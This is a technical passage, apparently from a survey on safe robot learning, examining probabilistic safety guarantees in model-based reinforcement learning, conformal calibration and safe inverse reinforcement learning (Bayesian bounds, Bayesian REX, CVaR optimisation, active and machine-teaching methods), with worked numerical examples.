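where T is the number of decisions, C the largest cost of one decision and σ the standard deviation of the disturbances. With seven state variables, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping this reduction below 1 over 20 decisions requires a version that matches the robot to within about 0.0001 in every state. Over 500 decisions, it has to match to within 0.00000015. The horizon that ruined the importance weights therefore causes trouble here too, although it enters as a square and not as an exponent.

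In simulation, Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions of the dynamics to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. SBSRL met the constraint throughout, while a baseline that used only the average model violated it in both tasks. The main experiments departed from the theorem in two ways. They drew a fresh prediction at each decision instead of following one version of the dynamics through the whole attempt, and they penalised constraint violations instead of strictly forbidding them.

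Their real robot was the same kind of race car. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then ran 75 episodes of learning with each of three random seeds. The reward improved, and the average cost stayed below the budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average of the cost predictions had higher costs.

The algorithm can miss good policies that it can't reach safely. It guarantees near-optimal performance only among policies connected to the starting point by a continuous path of safe policies. If walking and running are both safe for a robot but it stumbles at every speed in between, it might never learn to run.

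### Where the experiments depart from the theorems

| Work | What the theorem requires | What the experiment used |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Error limits that hold in all states at once | Two standard deviations in each state separately |
| Curi and colleagues | A calibrated model and a backup policy that meets the theorem's conditions | Five neural networks and a backup policy learned approximately |
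| Wendl and colleagues, race car | A calibrated model and a careful policy that is safe in every plausible model | An ensemble of neural networks and a careful policy trained in simulation or on logged data |
| Vignola and colleagues, race car | Enough sampled models to include one close to the truth | Five neural networks |

The first departure, a limit of two standard deviations, fails on the dangerous side in about 2.3 percent of states if the Gaussian process is right. Over a grid of 10,000 states, that averages about 230 failures, any of which could invalidate the certificate. The failures would tend to cluster, and many would occur where the pendulum has plenty of margin. The pendulum stayed up, but the stated probability no longer applies to the region as a whole.

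Replacing the Gaussian process with neural networks is a much larger change. Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, and the race car's controller used 45 inputs because it needed recent measurements to compensate for delays. An ensemble of neural networks can easily handle that much data and that many inputs. Its members start from different random weights, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. As with model-based bootstrapping, that spread does not include any error that all the members share.

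Vignola and colleagues describe their neural version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The same is true of the other two neural implementations. The experiments with physical robots tested algorithms that are similar, but not identical, to the ones in the proofs.

### Calibrating a model from its past errors

Conformal calibration can close part of this gap, because it does not assume smoothness and works with any model. Suppose the engineer has 99 attempts that she did not use to train the networks. For each attempt, she records the largest prediction error over all 500 decisions. She takes the 95th smallest of these 99 errors as her limit. If the next attempt comes from the same distribution as these 99, the probability that all its errors stay within the limit is at least 95 percent. A less accurate model gives a larger limit, but the 95 percent guarantee still holds.

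The 95 percent is an average over possible sets of calibration data, new attempts, and situations. It can therefore hold even if the errors exceed the limit every time the robot steps on a cable, as long as the robot rarely steps on one.

During learning, the next attempt comes from a different distribution than the earlier ones because the policy has changed. A faster gait reaches postures in which nobody has measured the model's errors. The errors measured on earlier gaits therefore apply least to the new gaits that the engineer most relies on the calibration to justify.

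If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between old and new attempts, the 95 percent guarantee falls by at most ε. In the earlier example of a motor whose commands shift by a fifth of a standard deviation, ε is about 0.97 after 500 decisions, so no guarantee remains. Keeping the loss to five percentage points would require a shift of no more than about 0.006 standard deviations. Reweighting the old errors would correct for a larger change, but it needs the importance weights that fail on long tasks.

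Adaptive versions widen the limit after each error that exceeds it and narrow it slightly otherwise. In the long run, the share of excessive errors approaches 5 percent no matter how the data change. But the limit widens only after the robot has made such an error, and these errors may all come right after a change of policy. With a typical adjustment rate of 0.05, the share after 100 attempts is guaranteed only to be within 20 percentage points of the target. This guarantee gives poor protection to a robot that breaks when it falls, although it is adequate for a forecast that somebody can correct.

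Vignola and colleagues note that conformal prediction typically gives guarantees after the fact. It fits most naturally at the end of each round of learning, when the engineer can freeze the policy, collect new attempts and calibrate on them. The engineer still needs another way to make those attempts safe.

### Assumptions that nobody can check

It is reasonable to doubt a 95 percent guarantee that depends on a B nobody can measure. The engineer can get almost any bound by choosing B, and the "95 percent" may give a manager far more confidence than the evidence justifies. It is also doubtful that disturbances are normally distributed in the rare events that matter most for safety, as Cheng and colleagues found with human drivers.

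But some assumption is unavoidable. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that in a system with sudden jumps, even a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour, so an engineer who assumes nothing about untried commands can never let the robot try one. With a theorem, she at least knows what the assumption is and can argue about whether B is plausible for her robot. An algorithm without a theorem also depends on assumptions, but she may not know what they are.

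Theorems can also lead to better algorithms. The proof for SBSRL requires a policy to be safe in every sampled model, and in experiments, relying on the average model instead led to violations in simulation and higher costs on the car. SOOPER's theorem assumes normally distributed noise added to the robot's response. Wendl and colleagues instead added uniformly distributed noise to the commands, up to a quarter of the largest possible command, and SOOPER still met its constraints in all the simulated tasks they tried.

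This evidence supports the design of the algorithms well, but the stated probability much less. The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL cover whole learning runs, so each run counts as one trial of the guarantee, however many attempts it contains. Even if a detailed record showed no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability that a run contains a violation would be 45 percent after five runs and 63 percent after three.

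Showing that at most 5 percent of runs contain a violation takes 59 runs without one. At 75 episodes per run, as in the race car experiment, that is 4,425 episodes on the robot. This is feasible for a toy car. For a larger robot, a laboratory could run most of the episodes in simulation, subject to the sim-to-real gap. Engineers have good reason to prefer these algorithms to unrestricted trial and error, but until someone has run this test, they should keep the support rig and the torque limits in place and not quote δ as the robot's probability of an accident.

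## Guarantees when the reward must be learned from people

Every guarantee so far assumes that somebody has written down a reward or a safety cost. For tasks like setting a table or lifting a patient out of bed, people usually find it easier to show the robot what they want. The robot can then infer a reward function from the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and look for behaviour that earns a lot of that reward.

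*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. She may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. Suppose an engineer assumes she wants it in the centre and shows that the robot puts it there in at least 99 percent of attempts. If she actually wants it above the cup, the robot will reliably put it in the wrong place once somebody moves the cup. More trials would only make the engineer more confident about a return calculated from the wrong reward.

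### Loss under someone else's reward

In his slides, Niekum defines safe imitation learning as bounding the robot's performance relative to the demonstrator's, with high confidence and without knowing the true reward. He writes this as a ratio, but most of the theory uses a difference. Let R* be the reward the demonstrator has in mind, π_E her policy and π the robot's. The loss is

loss = ρ(π_E, R*) − ρ(π, R*)

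and the engineer wants an upper bound on it that is wrong with probability at most δ.

This loss has no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles the loss but leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so researchers fix the scale, usually by requiring the absolute values of the reward's weights to add up to 1. The engineer can then compare two policies, but she can't work out from a loss of 0.5 how many plates the robot will break.

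### Matching the demonstrator's features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) bound the loss without having to recover the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the current state, each between 0 and 1. Only the weights w are unknown. For a car, one feature might be 1 during a collision and another 1 in the middle lane.

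Write μᵢ(π) for the average discounted total of feature i under policy π. The expected return is then w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π), so

loss = Σ wᵢ[μᵢ(π_E) − μᵢ(π)] ≤ the largest of the k differences |μᵢ(π_E) − μᵢ(π)|

because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. A robot that matches the demonstrator's total for every feature earns the same return as she does, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy by repeatedly finding weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, and then computing the best policy for those weights.

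The engineer has to estimate the demonstrator's totals from m demonstrations. Each total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The algorithm measures the mismatch as a Euclidean distance, and estimating each total to within ε/(2√k) keeps the error in that distance below ε/2. The other ε/2 allows for an imperfect match. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every feature in both directions, and dividing δ among the 2k possible errors, gives the number in their theorem:

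m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced 2k in the numerator with 18, if the features are right and the planning is exact. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that no return can exceed 10, and the engineer accepts a loss of 1 with δ = 0.05:

| Features | Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
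| 8 | about 9,200 | about 10,400 |
| 100 | about 166,000 | about 14,900 |

At one minute each, 9,200 demonstrations would take a person nearly four working weeks.

Unlike importance sampling, this method remains practical for long tasks. The number of demonstrations depends on ε(1 − γ), the accepted loss as a share of the largest possible return. If that share stays at 10 percent, a task with a much longer horizon needs longer demonstrations but not more of them. Higher precision requires far more demonstrations, and reducing the share from 10 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies their number by 10,000.

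Syed and Schapire also noted that a robot matching the demonstrator's features performs almost the same as she does, so it can't do much better. They treat the problem as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. If the engineer knows the sign of each weight, for example that collisions are never good, the robot can sometimes beat the demonstrator under every set of weights with those signs.

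Both guarantees depend on having the right features. Suppose the demonstrator also cares about something that no feature measures and that changes the reward by up to 0.05 per decision. With γ = 0.9, it can add 0.5 to her return and subtract 0.5 from the robot's, for an extra loss of 1. That equals the engineer's whole allowance, so Syed and Schapire's theorem could not guarantee a loss within the allowance with any number of demonstrations.

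### Sampling rewards that fit the demonstrations

The feature-matching bound covers all possible reward weights, including ones under which the demonstration makes no sense. Even if a driver carefully avoids every other car, the bound still includes rewards that favor collisions. Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to account for how likely each reward is.

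They assume that the demonstrator usually chooses good actions and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Write Q_R(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally under reward R. The probability that she chooses a is

exp(c × Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c × Q_R(s, b))

where the sum runs over all her possible actions b. The number c expresses how reliable she is. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, she chooses it 73 percent of the time when c is 10 and 99.995 percent of the time when c is 100. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated decisions shows how well a reward explains them.

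The bound then takes three steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior distribution, which combines a prior belief about rewards with how well each one explains the demonstrations. A random walk through the possible weights does this, spending more time at likely ones.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the best achievable return and subtract the return of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest and report the one in position j, where

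j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Here α is the quantile of interest, z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the grid-world experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves about 495 samples. For α = 0.95, the formula gives position 478. The 95th percentile of the sample is at position 471, and the extra seven places allow for having only 495 samples.

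The reported number is an upper confidence bound on the value at risk. Unlike the δ in earlier sections, its δ covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, which the engineer can reduce by running the computer longer. Uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants enters through α. With α = 0.95, up to 5 percent of the posterior probability can belong to rewards under which the loss is larger, possibly much larger.

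Brown and Niekum also change the comparison, measuring loss against the best possible policy for the demonstrator's reward instead of against the demonstrator's own performance. This standard is stricter when the demonstrator makes mistakes, and it allows the method to use fragments of demonstrations because it doesn't require her feature totals.

### One demonstration or 23,146

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds of 81 squares, where each square had one of eight types of terrain. The robot had to learn from an optimal demonstrator which terrains to avoid.

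| Demonstrations | Average bound on the loss, α = 0.95 | Bound from Syed and Schapire's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The new bound was at or above the true loss in 98 percent of cases. According to Brown and Niekum, the older theorem would need 23,146 demonstrations to give the bound of 0.94 that their method gave with one. Niekum's slides describe the method as four orders of magnitude more data efficient. The formula printed in their paper gives about 11,800 demonstrations for eight features and δ = 0.05, which is still a difference of four orders of magnitude.

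In these grid worlds, no policy can have a loss above 10, because the rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9. The older bound exceeds 10, and is therefore useless, until it has about 200 demonstrations. The new bound limits the loss to 9 percent of the maximum after a single demonstration.

Some of the reduction in demonstrations is real, because the Bayesian method uses more of the information in each one. Feature matching reduces a demonstration of 100 decisions to eight feature totals. The Bayesian method uses each decision separately, along with a model of where the other actions would have led, and the actions the demonstrator rejected provide a lot of information about what they want.

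The rest comes from a weaker guarantee. Syed and Schapire's number of demonstrations is sufficient for every reward that the features can express, however the demonstrator chooses her actions. Brown and Niekum's bound holds for most rewards in a posterior distribution, whose accuracy depends on the prior, the model of the demonstrator and the chosen c. All three suited the test problem. The experimenters drew the true weights at random from the unit ball over which their prior was uniform, and they set c to 100 for a demonstrator who never made mistakes.

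They also tried a demonstrator who took a random action 20 percent of the time. When c was above 1 and no more than 10, the bounds were accurate and tighter than a worst-case bound. When c was 50, they were often too low, because the model then treats a mistake that lowers the return by 0.2 as a one-in-22,000 event and so favors rewards under which the demonstrator's mistakes were intentional. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for experts, so an engineer who copied a customary setting could easily have got an invalid guarantee. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c to future work, and a handful of demonstrations gives an engineer little basis for choosing it.

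### A driver who avoids collisions

Their second test shows why a worst case over all rewards can be misleading even as a way to rank policies. A simulated car drives faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane road. The single demonstration, 100 decisions long, avoids all collisions and otherwise changes lanes at random. Brown and Niekum compared three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound from features | Bayesian bound, α = 0.95 |
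|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last because that policy spends most of its time in the right lane, unlike the demonstrator, and the bound must hold even if she cares only about lanes. Collisions are brief, so they add little to the feature totals, even under a policy that aims for other cars. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because a driver who cared only about lanes would have been unlikely to avoid every car.

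But the Bayesian bounds for a car that never crashes and one that ignores traffic are only 0.24 apart. An engineer who accepted any loss below 1.1 would approve both. She couldn't learn from the demonstration that the threshold should be 0.9, because the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary. The bound is much more useful for choosing between policies than for deciding whether the best one is safe enough.

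### Learning a reward from rankings

To score a candidate reward, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs Q_R, so it has to find the optimal behaviour for that reward. This takes a fraction of a second on a small grid, but a task with camera images requires training a new policy from scratch. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one sample for an Atari video game would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, 100,000 samples would take over a century. Training on a physical robot would be slower still, and each candidate reward would require more unapproved attempts.

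Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids planning by asking people a different question. Instead of explaining why the demonstrator chose each action, a reward has to explain why somebody preferred one whole trajectory to another. If a reward gives two trajectories the returns R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), the probability that the person prefers the second is

exp(β × R(τ₂)) / [exp(β × R(τ₁)) + exp(β × R(τ₂))]

where β plays the same role as c. Scoring a reward now requires only adding up its value along trajectories that already exist.

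To make this faster, the method first trains a neural network to summarise each game image in 64 numbers, using tasks such as predicting the next image and working out which action connected two images. It then freezes the network and treats the 64 numbers as features with unknown weights. Each trajectory's feature totals need computing only once, after which evaluating each candidate reward takes a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations, which give 66 pairs to compare, sampling 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop.

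Evaluating a policy is also quick once its feature totals are known. Multiplying these totals by each sampled set of weights gives 100,000 possible returns, and their 5th percentile is the 95 percent lower bound.

Getting those totals is the hard part on a robot. Each total is the expected return for one feature, so the engineer has to estimate it by running the new policy, reweighting an old log or relying on a model, all of which have the problems described in earlier sections. The percentile accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not for errors in the totals. For example, 20 attempts would give a poor estimate of a feature that is active only during rare accidents.

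### A policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on small grid worlds and five Atari games, but not on a physical robot. Given ten ranked but poor demonstrations per grid world, it learned a policy about as good as the one the older Bayesian method learned from ten optimal demonstrations. When each method had only two demonstrations, Bayesian REX's loss was about 40 times the older method's, because two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison.

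On the Atari games, policies trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best demonstration in all five. The researchers then checked whether the lower bounds could expose policies that exploit errors in the learned reward:

| Game | Policy | True score | Predicted return | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest trained policy | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | Best trained policy | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
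| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Weakest trained policy | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Optimised for the most likely reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing keeps the game running until it times out after almost 100,000 steps. Most of the sampled reward functions assign a small reward to each step, so this policy has the highest average predicted return. Selecting by the average alone would therefore choose it, even though its lower bound is by far the worst.

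The bounds are less reassuring in Breakout. The policy that does nothing has a higher lower bound than the weakest trained policy, which scores some points. The best policy has the worst bound, probably because it reaches parts of the game that none of the 12 demonstrations had shown. Adding one ranked trajectory each from the idle policy and the best policy corrected both errors, raising the best policy's bound to 289.1 and lowering the idle policy's to −13.5. But the researchers chose those trajectories knowing which policies were suspicious. With a robot, somebody would have to run the suspicious policy to get its trajectory.

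These experiments show that the bound can often rank policies, but they cannot show that it holds 95 percent of the time. The learned reward and the game's score have different scales, so there is no true return to compare the bound with. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk has explored the possible weights well, and the preferences are accurate. They list detecting a missing feature as future work.

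The preferences were accurate in the main experiments because the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. A person ranking them could easily misjudge one. Each of the 12 demonstrations appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so misjudging one can produce up to 11 wrong comparisons, and the formula treats each as a separate piece of evidence.

### Choosing a policy for many possible rewards

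The engineer can also use sampled rewards to choose a policy, not only to judge a finished one. Suppose a cleaning robot meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, and the engineer has 100 sampled rewards. In 95 of them, the pattern is harmless and driving across it earns 10. In the other five, it marks something fragile and driving across it earns −50. Going around it earns 5 in all 100.

| Choice | Average | 5th percentile (value at risk) | Average of the worst 5% |
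|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | 7 | 10 | −50 |
| Go around | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average and the value at risk both favour driving across. The value at risk does so because exactly 95 percent of the sampled rewards give 10, and it ignores how bad the rest are. Only the conditional value at risk (CVaR), in the last column, shows the danger.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

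λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where the engineer sets λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the robot drives across only if λ is above 0.965. The researchers suggest more caution for a car that detects an unknown object on the road than for a robot vacuuming an office carpet. They also warn that caring only about the worst cases can produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

CVaR is also easier to optimise. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Optimising CVaR instead is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The unknowns are how often the robot takes each action in each state, and the return under each sampled reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies.

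The linear programme needs a known model of the dynamics and a list of all the states, which would be far too long for a seven-joint arm. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics by adjusting the policy in small steps. This method may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

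Neither version protects against a feature that is missing from every sampled reward. If no feature distinguishes glass from plastic, all 100 rewards, including the worst five, treat a wine glass like a plastic cup. Optimisation can make this worse, since the fastest way to clear the table may be to throw everything into the sink.

### Asking for the most useful demonstration

The robot can reduce the remaining uncertainty by asking a person for help. The method of Brown, Cui and Niekum computes the best policy for the most likely reward. It then estimates the value at risk of that policy's loss from each possible starting state, asks the person what to do in the state where this value is highest, and updates the posterior. It repeats these steps until the value at risk is below a chosen limit for every starting state.

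Earlier methods can waste questions because they ask about the states where the robot is most unsure which action to take. In one grid world, the earlier method asked twice about squares from which the robot couldn't avoid the adjacent blue terrain. The new method's second question was about yellow terrain, where the answer could change the robot's route.

In a variant, the robot shows a short trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. Choosing each trajectory took 0.01 seconds, while a method that calculates how much information each answer would provide took 866 seconds. The slower method learned more from each trajectory, but few people would wait 14 minutes for the next one. Brown and colleagues also report better results than standard active methods in simulated driving and in a task where a robot learned where to place a spoon and a vase.

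With the stopping rule, the robot can determine when it has enough demonstrations, which it can't do if their number is fixed in advance. But the rule still depends on c, the person's assumed reliability. If the engineer sets c too high, the estimated value at risk drops too quickly, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations before it has learned the task correctly.

### People who misjudge risks

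A demonstrator can also depart from the model without being careless. The usual assumption is that people maximise expected utility with fixed probabilities, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people do not behave this way when probabilities are unclear. Their approach allows for people who act on subjectively distorted probabilities.

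Suppose a detour costs 1 point and avoids a 1 percent chance of a collision. If a driver doesn't take the detour, the standard model implies that a collision costs her less than 100 points. But if she believes the chance is only 0.2 percent, a collision could cost her up to 500. The robot would then drive too aggressively wherever it estimates the probability of a collision correctly. Seeing her make the same choice a thousand times would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, and no setting of c would fix it, because her choices aren't random.

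A more flexible model of the demonstrator can represent this, but it has more unknowns to learn from the same demonstrations. The engineer needs to vary the situation, for example by also giving the driver choices where the probability is obvious.

### Demonstrations chosen to teach

The last of Niekum's "bad assumptions" was that demonstrations are independent random samples, but people who teach usually pick examples that make their point. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Brown and Niekum studied which examples teach best.

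When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each demonstrated choice rules out all weights under which another action would have been better. Niekum's slides call the remaining weights that lead to the same optimal behaviour a behavioural equivalence class. A good set of demonstrations rules out all weights outside that class with as few examples as possible. Finding the smallest set is a covering problem, and repeatedly adding the example that rules out the most new alternatives gives a good approximate solution.

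A robot can reverse this reasoning and favour rewards that the demonstrations it received would have taught well. Suppose the robot loses between 0 and 20 points for crossing a wet patch, with all values equally likely at first, and 1 point for each metre of detour. The house has two wet patches, one with a 12-metre detour and one with a 16-metre detour. The person gives a single demonstration, going around the patch with the 12-metre detour.

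If she came across that patch by chance, the robot learns that the penalty for crossing is between 12 and 20 points. If she was teaching, the robot can infer that the penalty is probably between 12 and 16, which halves the range without another demonstration. Had the penalty been above 16, going around the second patch would have been a better example, since it would have ruled out everything below 16.

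Now suppose the true cost is 19 and she used the first patch because it was nearer. The robot will drive through the second patch, which she would have gone around. The ordinary reading would have kept 19 as a possibility, and a cautious policy could have allowed for it. Assuming good teaching makes the robot overconfident when the teaching is poor, and the robot cannot tell from the demonstration alone which kind of teacher gave it.

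Niekum's slides report a gain in efficiency on a small chain of states when the demonstrations were informative. That supports assuming demonstrations are informative when people have learned how to teach the robot, or when the robot chooses the questions. With a new owner, the engineer would do better to treat the demonstrations as ordinary behaviour and ask for a few more.

### Letting people judge the attempts

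For many tasks, the engineer can avoid inferring a reward. A person can usually tell whether a robot has set a table well, even if she can't write a formula for it. If she judges each attempt as right or wrong, her judgements are binary returns, and the exact bounds for counting failures apply. These bounds require no features, prior or value of c. If she accepts all 299 attempts in a test, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that she would reject fewer than 1 percent of future attempts under the same conditions.

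People can test a policy with their judgements only once there is a policy to run, and only where somebody can safely watch it fail. A robot still needs a learned reward to decide what to do in a kitchen it has never seen. Engineers can use a reward learned under doubtful assumptions to find a policy and then test that policy with human judgements, just as they can use a biased estimator to choose the candidate for a high-confidence test.

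Watching 299 attempts is tedious, so engineers may prefer to label them automatically. In a 2026 study by Deng and colleagues, a pretrained model labelled a real block-stacking robot's attempts correctly 83 percent of the time. With that accuracy, the measured success rate can be wrong by up to 17 percentage points. A person could check a random sample of the labels and correct the measured rate with prediction-powered inference, which Badithela and colleagues used to correct simulated scores.

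As with simulated scores, the automatic judge stops saving work when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds half the time, the judge could save up to about a third of the person's work, provided its wrong labels are split evenly between false successes and false failures. If the policy succeeds 99 percent of the time, a judge with the same accuracy would produce far more wrong labels than there are real failures, and the person would do better to watch every attempt herself.
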